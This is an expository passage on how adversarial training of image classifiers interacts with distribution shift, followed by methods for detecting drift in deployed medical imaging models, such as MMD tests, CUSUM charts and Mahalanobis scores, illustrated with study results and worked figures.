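Adversarial training has very different effects on kinds of shift other than noise. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* using Fourier analysis, which writes any image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry its broad shading, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail.

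Random noise adds much more fine detail than natural images contain, and blur removes fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter broad shading. Ordinary networks can make good use of very fine detail. When Yin and colleagues filtered out everything except that detail, people could see almost nothing in the pictures, but a network trained on them still classified more than 50% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

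Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad shading. If the Fourier account is right, this should help with noise and blur but hurt with fog and contrast. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, averaged over five severities of each corruption. AutoAugment trains on a varied mixture of image transformations, without attacks. Its brightness and contrast changes were removed to keep the test fair.

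| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |

The adversarially trained model is less accurate than the ordinary model on all images, which explains part of the gap between them in fog. But fog also lowered its accuracy by about 15 points from its score on unaltered images, compared with only 6 points for the ordinary model.

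The result for contrast is less clear. In these figures, reduced contrast lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by fewer points than the ordinary model's. But Ford and colleagues report 92.2% accuracy for the ordinary model under the same corruption, which would reverse that comparison. At the most severe level, they found that the ordinary model scored 85.7% and the adversarially trained one 55.3%.

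Frequency does not explain everything. When Yin and colleagues also trained a model on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3% instead of rising. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad shading, because broad shading holds most of the information in natural images.

The attacks that succeeded against the adversarially trained model mostly changed broad shading rather than fine detail, so compressing an image to remove fine detail would not be a dependable defence. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its data, training method and architecture. A result from small photographs may therefore not hold for a mammography system.

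### Backgrounds and other spurious cues

A spurious cue is something in the image that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Water, for example, usually appears behind a boat, but a boat on a trailer is still a boat. Such a cue can be large and easy to see, so an attacker limited to tiny changes may find it hard to alter. It is then a robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, even though it fails when the background changes.

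Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show mathematically how adversarial training can increase reliance on these cues. Their simplest model predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. If θ is the list of weights and ε is the attacker's limit, the worst attack turns the squared error on each example into

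(|prediction error| + ε‖θ‖)²

Here ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights, in a way that depends on the type of limit. Adversarial training therefore favours small weights.

When a core feature and a spurious one nearly always have the same value, a model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each, and make almost the same predictions. If the attacker's change to the features is limited in ℓ2 norm, the furthest it can move a prediction is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for the first model and 0.71 for the second. The attacker can therefore move the second model's prediction only 71% as far, so adversarial training favours the model that uses the spurious feature.

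Under an ℓ∞ limit, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights. It is 1 for both models, so splitting the weight gives no advantage. The advantage returns if the spurious feature varies over a larger range than the core one, because a smaller weight on it then has the same effect.

Moayeri and colleagues tested this on 20 adversarially trained networks. One test used objects cut from photographs and placed on backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. Relative to accuracy with same-class backgrounds, random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 9.7% and of a ResNet-50 trained against a strong ℓ2 attack by 18.9%. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks depended on backgrounds more than the ordinary networks did, compared with five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks, as expected from the theory.

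They also reversed the experiment by tinting training photographs slightly red or green according to their class. When the test photographs were tinted the same way, networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack. The example is contrived, but it shows that a shortcut can make a model harder to attack.

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 models on a wider range of shifts. Adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.9% to 9.1% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. It raised accuracy from 35.4% to 40.3% on drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes. These images change an object's texture but keep much of its shape, and adversarially trained networks rely more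 on shape.

After adversarial training, the same ResNet-50 also did worse overall on artificial corruptions, unlike most of the medical models that Mouton and colleagues tested. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a defence against attacks will help with corruptions, let alone with a new patient population.

### Which shifts share a cause with attacks

Random noise is the shift most closely related to attacks. A camera at night or an X-ray machine at a low dose collects fewer photons, so its images are grainier. The distance formula links errors on such images to errors an attacker can reach, and adversarial training reduced both in the CIFAR-10 tests. Blur and compression also damage fine detail, which many attacks exploit. A sharpness change like the one in Aberdeen might affect the same features, but the jump in recalls there does not show which features were responsible.

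Learned features explain less of the accuracy lost in fog, because part of that loss comes from missing information. Adversarial training can worsen the rest of the loss, but training on varied images helped in the CIFAR-10 tests.

When a model relies on a spurious cue, training it to resist attack can make it more vulnerable to shift. For example, a pathology model may recognise a hospital by the colour of its stain, which covers the whole slide. Training against small pixel changes gives the model little reason to ignore the colour and might make it rely on the colour more. The experiments on backgrounds used everyday photographs, so this is still a prediction for pathology. A developer could test it by comparing models trained with and without this method on slides with altered stains.

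Pure label shift and a change in the definition of a defect have no such connection with attacks, because label shift leaves the images of each class the same and a new definition leaves all the images the same. If a customer tightened the limit on scratch length, even a model that no attacker could fool would keep passing scratches that met the old limit but exceed the new one.

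## What happens to adversarial defences when the data shift

Developers usually measure robust accuracy on test images from the same source as the training images. A hospital that buys a defended model runs it on its own images, where accuracy and resistance to attack may both be lower. The two are linked. An attacker can always leave an image as it is, so an image that the model already gets wrong counts as wrong under attack too. Robust accuracy is therefore a product:

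robust accuracy = clean accuracy × share of correct answers that survive the attack

In tests on shifted data, clean accuracy usually falls, and so does the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. Robust accuracy then falls by a larger proportion than clean accuracy.

### A defended model at an unseen hospital

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, 2022) trained models to recognise tumours in Camelyon17 tissue slides from four hospitals and tested them on slides from a fifth. For the defended model, half of the training loss came from unaltered slides and half from slides altered by a five-step attack. In both training and testing, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 2/255 of the full range.

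At the unseen hospital, the defended model's clean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.4%, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 83.3% to 61.0%. A hospital that checked only clean accuracy would see the 4-point loss but miss the 22-point loss under attack. The defence was still far better than none, because a model with ordinary training had robust accuracy below 1% at both the old hospitals and the new one.

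The team ran the same test on four collections of everyday images, each time holding back one style, source or camera location. The last column of the table shows robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Images | Clean accuracy, old → new | Robust accuracy, old → new | Surviving share, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 87% → 67% |
| Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 82% → 75% |
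| Household and office objects (OfficeHome) | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 73% → 65% |
| Photographs from several collections (VLCS) | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 74% → 68% |
| Wildlife cameras (TerraIncognita) | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 74% → 14% |

The surviving share fell in all five cases, so the defence itself weakened. On three of the everyday collections, though, most of the lost robust accuracy came from extra mistakes on unaltered images. The tissue slides are unusual because the model made few extra mistakes of this kind but became much easier to attack.

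Adversarial training lost almost all of its protective effect on the wildlife images from new camera locations, where robust accuracy was 4%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from those locations by 17 points, compared with 44.1% for a model with ordinary training.

Distance to the decision boundary may explain the results on tissue slides. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary an image falls, while robust accuracy also requires the image to be further from the boundary than the attacker can move it. A shift that brings images closer to the boundary therefore harms robust accuracy first. For example, if the distances are normally distributed, with a mean of three times the attacker's limit and a standard deviation equal to the limit, clean accuracy is 99.9% and robust accuracy is 97.7%. If a new stain reduces the mean to twice the limit, clean accuracy falls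 by about 2 points, to 97.7%, but robust accuracy falls by almost 14, to 84.1%.

A stronger version of adversarial training, TRADES, adds a penalty when the model's predictions for an image and its attacked copy differ. It gave higher robust accuracy on both old and new data in all five collections. At the unseen hospital, its robust accuracy was 67.6% and its clean accuracy was 90.5%. These figures are approximate because robust accuracy there varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

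### Why similar-looking images are no reassurance

Measuring robust accuracy at a new site requires labelled local images and someone who can run the attacks. It would be easier to predict the loss of robustness from how much the new images differ from the old ones. Alhamoud and colleagues tested this approach using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. A higher FID means that the sets are less alike.

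One study held back each of the four PACS styles in turn and measured how much the average certified radius for changes in an image's size and position shrank on the unseen style. Photographs differed most from the other three styles, with an FID of 34.3, yet the certificates held up best on them. For changes in position, the average radius was even slightly larger on photographs than on the training styles.

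The paper does not explain this result, but there are two plausible reasons. FID compares whole sets of images without using their labels or the model's decision boundary, which determines how easy an image is to attack. The networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so photographs were not really new data. Either way, a hospital whose slides look like the vendor's still can't assume that a defence will hold.

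### Losses across 706 models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 models, nearly all of them adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The benchmark has 23 data shifts, of which 15 are artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, and eight are new collections of photographs or artworks. It also includes six attacks that the models were not trained against, which the team ran on unshifted images. Each model needed 80 rounds of attacks, so the team used a method about 32 times faster than AutoAttack. On unshifted images, robust accuracy differed between the two methods by 0.16 points on average.

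| Training images and attack limit | Average loss of robust accuracy, data shifts | Average loss, unforeseen attacks | Predicted ceiling, data shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 points | 18 points | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 points | 42 points | 71% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 points | 22 points | 43% |

The data shifts reduced the accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ limit from 70.7% to 44.4% when it was attacked, and from 93.2% to 76.0% when it was not. The share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack therefore fell from 76% to 58%. The CIFAR-10 models lost an average of 30 points in fog and 32 under reduced contrast, which fits the finding that adversarial training makes networks rely more on broad shading.

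Li and colleagues conclude that models with higher robust accuracy on the original data lose more of it under shift. This is true in percentage points, but not always as a share of the original robust accuracy. The top model lost 26 points, or 37% of its robust accuracy. The weakest model in the same ranking table lost 18 points, falling from 43.3% to 25.3%, or 42% of its robust accuracy. The stronger model is still the better choice on shifted data, but its advantage is smaller.

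A model can also lose far more robustness than average. One model trained with a method called HAT lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other HAT models did not have this problem, so the cause may be that particular training run rather than the method. Models that combined adversarial training with AutoAugment also lost an unusual amount under noise, although less than the HAT model. Testing these models only on the original images would not have revealed the weakness.

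Unforeseen attacks change the threat model instead of the data. Resistance to small pixel changes carried over fairly well to slightly larger ones, but among the CIFAR-10 models trained under the ℓ∞ limit, it had almost no correlation with resistance to slight warping of the image. A robust accuracy figure therefore applies to the attack tested and is not a general measure of security for a hospital or carmaker.

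### The predicted ceiling

For most of the data shifts, a straight line closely predicts a model's robust accuracy on shifted data from its robust accuracy on the original data:

robust accuracy (shifted) ≈ slope × robust accuracy (original) + intercept

The line often accounted for more than 90% of the variation between models (R² above 0.9). A developer comparing models can therefore learn something about their performance on shifted data by testing them on the original data, provided that someone has already fitted the line for that shift.

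The ceiling is the robust accuracy the equation predicts on shifted data when robust accuracy on the original data is 100%. For ImageNet, it is 43%. Even if current methods improved until models classified every original photograph correctly under any attack within the limit, the equation predicts that they would misclassify 57% of the shifted photographs, either under attack or without one.

This extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the data. The best ImageNet model had a robust accuracy of 59.8% on the original photographs and 23.6% on the shifted ones, so there are no data for the last 40 points of the line. The evidence is also weakest near the point where the extrapolation starts. When Li and colleagues removed the weaker CIFAR-10 models, the correlation fell for several shifts, including noise, fog and contrast. The strongest models use more varied training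 methods, and a new method could follow a different line.

The predicted ceiling of 43% is also an average over shifts that behave very differently. For fog on ImageNet, the slope is only about 0.1, so a gain of 10 points on clear photographs brings about 1 point in fog. The predicted ceilings for individual shifts range from nearly zero to 100%. The 43% is best read as a forecast for more of the same kind of training, not as proof that a higher figure is impossible.

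Li and colleagues looked for methods with higher robust accuracy on shifted images than the linear trend predicts from their robust accuracy on the original images. Extra training data, larger networks and newer architectures raised robust accuracy on shifted images, but mostly by raising it on the original images as well. One method, variation regularization, was about 1.5 points above the trend under the data shifts. However, its clean accuracy on the original images was only 72.7%, compared with 86.5% for an adversarially trained model that had almost the same robust accuracy on shifted images.

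### Whether one remedy solves both problems

Some developers train models specifically to withstand corruptions. Li and colleagues attacked two of the leading methods from RobustBench's corruption ranking, CARD-Deck and PLAT. They also tested MSD+REx, a method for training a model against several attacks while keeping its performance similar across them. The table compares all three methods with a small network that had standard adversarial training, all on CIFAR-10.

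| | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, shifted | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MSD+REx | 78.0% | 59.9% | 43.3% | 26.2% |

CARD-Deck was 19 points more accurate than the adversarially trained network on shifted images but had almost no resistance to attack. MSD+REx, which combines two kinds of training, was worse than standard adversarial training on all four measures. Combining two kinds of training therefore doesn't guarantee the benefits of both, though other combinations may work.

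Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, report better results from a combined method on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. Their method, RTDA, minimises a loss with two parts:

L(f(x + δ), y) + λ × JSD(f(x), f(g(x)), f(x + δ))

The first term penalises wrong predictions on the attacked image, x + δ. The second uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) to measure how much the model's predictions differ between the original image, the attacked image and g(x), an artificially varied copy of the original with, for example, higher contrast. The JSD is zero when all three predictions agree, and λ sets the weight of this second term.

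On X-rays, RTDA had a low Brier score on both ordinary and high-contrast images, and its accuracy under strong attacks was only 3 to 5 points below that of plain adversarial training. On mammograms, it was more accurate under attack than the six other methods until stronger attacks pushed its accuracy below 40%. On ultrasound, its accuracy stayed above 70% under the strongest attack, while the accuracy of RobustAugMix, an earlier combined method, fell to about 30%. But RobustAugMix did better on the shifted ultrasound images, and RTDA lost some accuracy on unaltered ones.

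These results do not show that RTDA would protect against both problems in a hospital. The shift was an artificial change in contrast, of the same kind that RTDA had trained on, which is very different from a shift to images from an unfamiliar scanner. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also attacked only unshifted images, so the study does not show how much protection would remain after a shift.

The mammogram attacks may also have been too weak. Even the model with ordinary training stayed above 50% accuracy until the attack was quite strong, and adversarial training improved accuracy by no more than 5 points at most attack strengths. The paper suggests that high-resolution images are harder to attack, but its 20-step attack may have missed changes that AutoAttack would have found.

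### Newer vision models

Recent studies often test adversarial attacks and data shifts separately. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted 40 pretrained networks to six image datasets, using two kinds of adversarial training and three ways of updating the weights. It tested each of the 1,440 resulting models on unaltered images, under three types of attack and on images with common corruptions, but did not attack the corrupted images.

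Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, ahead of newer attention-based designs. The comparison covers only networks with up to 90 million weights, so larger models may rank differently. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) also tests robustness to attacks and to shifts separately, using a vision transformer, which is an attention-based network.

Developers often give CLIP, the model that OpenAI trained on images and captions, adversarial training with an ordinary classification loss. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues for using the loss from CLIP's original training instead, which rewards the model for matching each image to its own caption, and reports that this makes CLIP more robust across new datasets and domain shifts. If the result holds for medical or factory images, developers could use this method to make a defence less dependent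 on the site where the training data came from.

### What a certificate guarantees after a shift

Cohen and colleagues' randomized smoothing theorem applies regardless of where an image came from. A certificate for a slide from a new hospital is therefore as valid as one for a slide from the old hospitals, and the model's answer is just as stable within the certified radius.

Both before and after a shift, the certificate guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same for any change within the radius, even if that answer is wrong. If a new stain leads a smoothed model to label 99% of the noisy copies of a tumour slide as healthy tissue, no change within the radius will correct the mistake.

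A certificate for one image also does not extend to a new scan of the same tissue. A Camelyon17 image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 colour values. If another scanner changes each value by 10/255, the ℓ2 distance between the two images is 6.5. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, the method can certify a radius of at most about 0.95, even if every copy receives the same label.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose certificates reach at least that radius. It depends on the test images, so a developer has to measure it again with labelled images after a shift. Alhamoud and colleagues found that the average certified radius for pixel changes fell by about 6% on unseen styles in PACS and by four times as much on images from an unseen hospital.

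The certificates carried over as well as they did partly because tolerance to noise carried over. A smoothed classifier tends to perform poorly if the network inside it can't handle noise (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025), so developers usually train that network on noisy images. When Alhamoud and colleagues tested networks on unseen PACS styles with moderate noise, those trained this way were 75.1% accurate, compared with 52.7% for those trained without noise. Certificates against rotation hardly changed at the unseen hospital, because a small patch of tissue looks much the same whichever way up it is.

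*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) reports that the average certified radius of smoothed models fell by up to 56% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The worst corruptions altered broad or medium-scale patterns, and training on fine-grained noise does little to protect against such changes. Wrong answers count as a radius of zero in the average radius, so the fall could reflect more errors, smaller radii or both.

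*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a different kind of certificate, which bounds how much a model's accuracy can change if the new distribution lies within a stated Wasserstein distance of the old one. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the old images would have to move for their distribution to match the new one. If a model is 95% accurate and the certificate allows a loss of at most 10 points, accuracy stays at or above 85% under every shift within the stated distance.

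A hospital can rely on this guarantee only if it knows that its shift is within the stated distance, and the size of a shift is hard to estimate for images with thousands or millions of pixels. The guarantee also holds only if the correct labels stay the same as the images change, so it gives no protection against concept shift.

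## Detecting drift after deployment and correcting it

A hospital can ask three different questions about a vision model that is already in use:

- Have the images changed? A two-sample test compares a batch of recent images with a batch of older ones. It needs no labels.
- Has accuracy fallen? A control chart follows the model's errors over time. It needs the correct answer for each case, which may arrive years later.
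- Is this image unfamiliar? An out-of-distribution score measures how far a single image lies from a reference set, and it is available before anyone acts on the model's output.

Checking whether the images have changed and checking whether the model is still accurate often give different results. For example, a new scanner can change every image without causing any errors, and a model can miss cancers in images that look ordinary.

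### Comparing batches of images

A mammogram has millions of pixel values, too many to compare directly, so most tests compare a network's embeddings of the images instead. One common test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a function k that gives the similarity of two embeddings, close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant ones. If x and x′ are images from the old batch and y and y′ are images from the new one, then

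MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

When both batches come from the same distribution, images are about as similar across the batches as within them, and the MMD is near zero. To see how large the MMD could be by chance, the program shuffles all the images into two random batches and recalculates it, usually hundreds of times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the program reports drift.

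A classifier-based test trains a network to tell old images from new ones, then evaluates it on held-out images. If the network does better than chance, the old and new images differ.

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared three such tests on 130,486 retinal photographs from California. They trained a model to grade diabetic eye disease and simulated drift by filling the new batch with images from a single subgroup. The classifier-based test did best overall. The table shows how often it detected each change after training on 1,000 images, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

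| New batch contains only | 50 images tested | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other conditions, such as glaucoma | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of barely adequate quality | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Women | 4% | 8% | 4% |

How easily a shift can be detected is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The test needed 30,000 training images to detect the change to women only, and even then it succeeded 79% of the time. Missing that change would have done little harm, because the grading model's sensitivity to disease that needed referral was 66% in both women and men. The change to patients with other conditions was easy to detect, but the model's sensitivity was higher in that group, 82% compared with 58% in the rest.

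These simulated shifts were also extreme. A clinic's patients rarely become all women suddenly, and a test needs more images to detect a partial change.

### Chest X-rays through the arrival of COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on a real event. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a model for detecting 14 findings. They repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, using a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on the embeddings and the model's outputs together.

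The model's AUROC, averaged over the findings, barely changed when COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. The MMD test detected both its arrival and the end of the first wave, each after a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that monitoring performance alone is a poor proxy for data drift.

That is true, but hospitals worry about drift mainly because it may cause errors, and a flat AUROC could also mean that this drift caused few. The study cannot establish whether it did. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings. The labels came from a program that read the radiologists' reports, and the program may have made different mistakes on reports about a new disease. The AUROC measures only ranking, so it would not have revealed a threshold problem like the one in Aberdeen. Averaging can also hide changes in individual findings. When Kore and colleagues simulated an influx of patients from one hospital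 site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

The study also shows how much data these tests need. In simulations with 4,000 images per batch, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30% before the test detected it. The test detected a 40% increase in men with 4,000 images but never with 500. The arrival of COVID-19 was detectable with only 500 images, so it must have been a very large change. A large radiology provider might collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could take months.

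Repeated testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, a hospital that runs one test a month can expect a false alarm about every 20 months. If it runs six independent tests a month, one per patient group, it can expect at least one false alarm in about one month out of four.

### Drift that does no harm

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, measured both drift and accuracy on the Camelyon17 tissue slides. They used three hospitals with the same scanner as the reference and compared them with two others that each had a different scanner. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of those two and compared the shift with the ordinary variation between batches from the reference hospitals.

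The shift measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) was about 25 times the ordinary variation at both hospitals, but the model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. The shift measured by Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance by the spread of the reference data, was twice as large at the hospital where AUROC rose as at the one where it fell.

Guan and Zhou propose watching the model's confidence as well. If p is the predicted probability of a tumour, their index is

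2 × average |p − 0.5|

The index is 0 when the model is undecided about every image and 1 when it is certain about all of them. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where the AUROC dropped and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. This is encouraging, but the 40 batches came from only two hospitals, so in effect they are two tests of the index. The index could also mislead if a machine lowered everyone's scores, as the Philips machine did in the Swiss screening study. Healthy women's scores would move further from the threshold, and because most women are healthy, the index would probably rise while the model missed more cancers.

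Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, give a mathematical reason why embeddings can change without consequence. The last step of their chest X-ray models multiplies a list of 1,024 features, h, by a table of weights, W, and adds a constant list, b, to get the outputs, z:

z = Wh + b

If a model computes its outputs as Wh + b, where h is the vector of features, then any change δ to h that satisfies Wδ = 0 leaves the outputs exactly the same. The features could move in 1,019 independent directions without affecting the five outputs that the team studied. The team then made changes that preserved all 18 of the models' outputs. A monitor of the embeddings raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor of the five outputs never did.

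The team also tried 30 visible changes to the images, such as blur, noise and rotation. The embedding monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Signals based on the outputs best predicted whether the models' probabilities would get worse, but an embedding signal best predicted a loss of AUROC. Neither model met the study's own minimum accuracy on these X-rays, so the results are evidence about monitors but not about safety in a clinic.

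An alarm from a two-sample test is therefore best treated as a reason to label some recent cases and measure the model's errors on them. Even this check can go wrong if the sample no longer matches the current mix of patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that audits 90 men and 10 women every month. If the model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, the audit shows an error rate of 9.2%. If women then become 90% of the patients, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the audit still shows 9.2%.

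### How long a chart takes to notice missed cancers

A clinic that sees 50 cancers a year and uses a model with 90% sensitivity can expect the model to miss 5 of them, or 10 if sensitivity falls to 80%. One year's count is a poor way to detect that drop because the count varies by chance. With sensitivity still at 90%, the model would miss eight or more cancers in about one year in eight. At 80%, it would miss seven or fewer in about one year in five.

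A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart uses each result as it arrives. It keeps a running score, S, that starts at zero and changes after every cancer:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Wᵢ)

The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. The step W depends on the acceptable miss rate, θ₀, and the miss rate that the chart is meant to detect, θ₁. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the two values:

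- log(θ₁/θ₀) for a missed cancer
- log((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) for a cancer that the model caught

With miss rates of θ₀ = 10% and θ₁ = 20%, a missed cancer adds 0.69 to the score and a detected one subtracts 0.12. Scaled and rounded, these become +6 and −1. At 90% sensitivity, ten cancers lower the score by 3 points on average, so it keeps returning to zero. At 80%, they raise it by 4 points on average. Because the score cannot go below zero, a long period of good performance does not delay the alarm when sensitivity later falls.

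A threshold that causes fewer false alarms also takes longer to detect drift. The table gives the exact averages for this clinic, assuming the score starts at zero.

| Alarm threshold | Between false alarms, at 90% sensitivity | Delay in noticing a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 64 cancers (1.3 years) | 18 cancers (4 months) |
| 20 points | 247 cancers (5 years) | 37 cancers (9 months) |
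| 25 points | 490 cancers (10 years) | 49 cancers (12 months) |

A clinic that accepts one false alarm every five years takes nine months on average to notice that its model has started missing twice as many cancers. In that time the model misses about seven cancers, roughly half of which it would have caught before.

A higher threshold can also cause a chart to miss changes when the monitoring period is short. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM charts in 48 simulated runs on clinical risk models that did not use images. Doubling the threshold reduced the number of runs with a false alarm from 11 to 3, but also reduced the number with a detected change from 41 to 38.

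Ten clinics of the same size that pooled their results would have 500 cancers a year and would notice a 20-point fall common to all of them in about a month. But pooling makes a problem at a single site harder to detect. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, simulated drift in a model's outputs at four sites. A single monitor for the pooled outputs detected 55% of the drifted batches, while separate monitors, each using its own site's past outputs, detected 86%. The separate monitors also raised false alarms on 14% of unchanged batches, compared with 7% for the single monitor. These figures are rough because the simulation had reference data for only 235 patients, 11 of them at one site.

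Splitting the data by patient group also delays detection. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) proposes CUSUM charts that track a model's sensitivity when the mix of subgroups changes. If one group has 10 of the clinic's 50 cancers a year, a separate chart for that group would take nearly four years to detect the same fall in sensitivity at the 20-point threshold.

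### Answers that arrive late or never

All these delays are measured from the day the clinic learns whether the model missed a cancer. The clinic usually discovers a missed cancer when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. If it waits two years before counting an examination as correctly cleared, the average delay at the 20-point threshold grows from nine months to nearly three years. *CGR-CUSUM* describes the same difficulty with medical implants, where a chart based on failures within one year ran a year behind charts that updated continuously.

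Sometimes acting on the model's output changes the outcome. If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and prompt treatment prevents it, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) calls a monitoring chart that ignores this effect naive. One of its alternatives weights patients by how likely they were to receive the treatment they got. To estimate those chances, the hospital first has to run a study of how its doctors treat patients once the model is in use.

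Monitoring the model's outputs avoids the wait. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) tracked the share of examinations that a model classified as negative, using breast images from the public EMBED collection. The CUSUM chart detected a drift of 1.5 standard deviations after 5 days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms.

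For daily figures like these, the upward score takes the form

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

Here xᵢ is the day's figure, μ₀ is its normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), users often set k at half a standard deviation and the alarm threshold at four standard deviations. A drift of 1.5 standard deviations then adds an average of one standard deviation a day to the score, which should reach the threshold in about four days, close to the result from the breast images.

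A drift of that size is fairly large. If a model normally calls 90% of examinations negative and processes 40 a day, 1.5 standard deviations is about 7 percentage points. Five days at that pace covers only 200 women, and at the rate in the German screening programme about one of them would have cancer. The chart can quickly show that the model is flagging more or fewer women, but it cannot count missed cancers in that time. For hospitals that want to choose their own balance, Prathapan has also presented AIM-CU, a tool that sets the chart from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates the delay in detecting drift.

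Another substitute for labels is how often doctors agree with the model. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked readers at two NHS trusts to accept or reject the outputs of two commercial chest X-ray products at ten points over three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other, although the models had not changed. The paper suggests that the readers were coming to rely on the models too much. A hospital that used agreement to measure accuracy could mistake this reliance for an improvement in the model.

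The study includes authors from the company that makes the monitoring software. The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the team extracted the second trust's data too late to analyse its images or model outputs. A hospital that wants to investigate a slow drift needs to keep records for much longer.

### Scoring a single image

An out-of-distribution score is usually a distance. One common version, the squared Mahalanobis distance, compares an image's embedding, z, with the mean, μ, and covariance matrix, Σ, of the reference embeddings:

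D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how features vary together, so a given difference counts for less in a feature that normally varies a lot. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, an image that is 3 units from the mean in both has D² = 9 + 1 = 10. The software sends an image for human review if its score exceeds a threshold.

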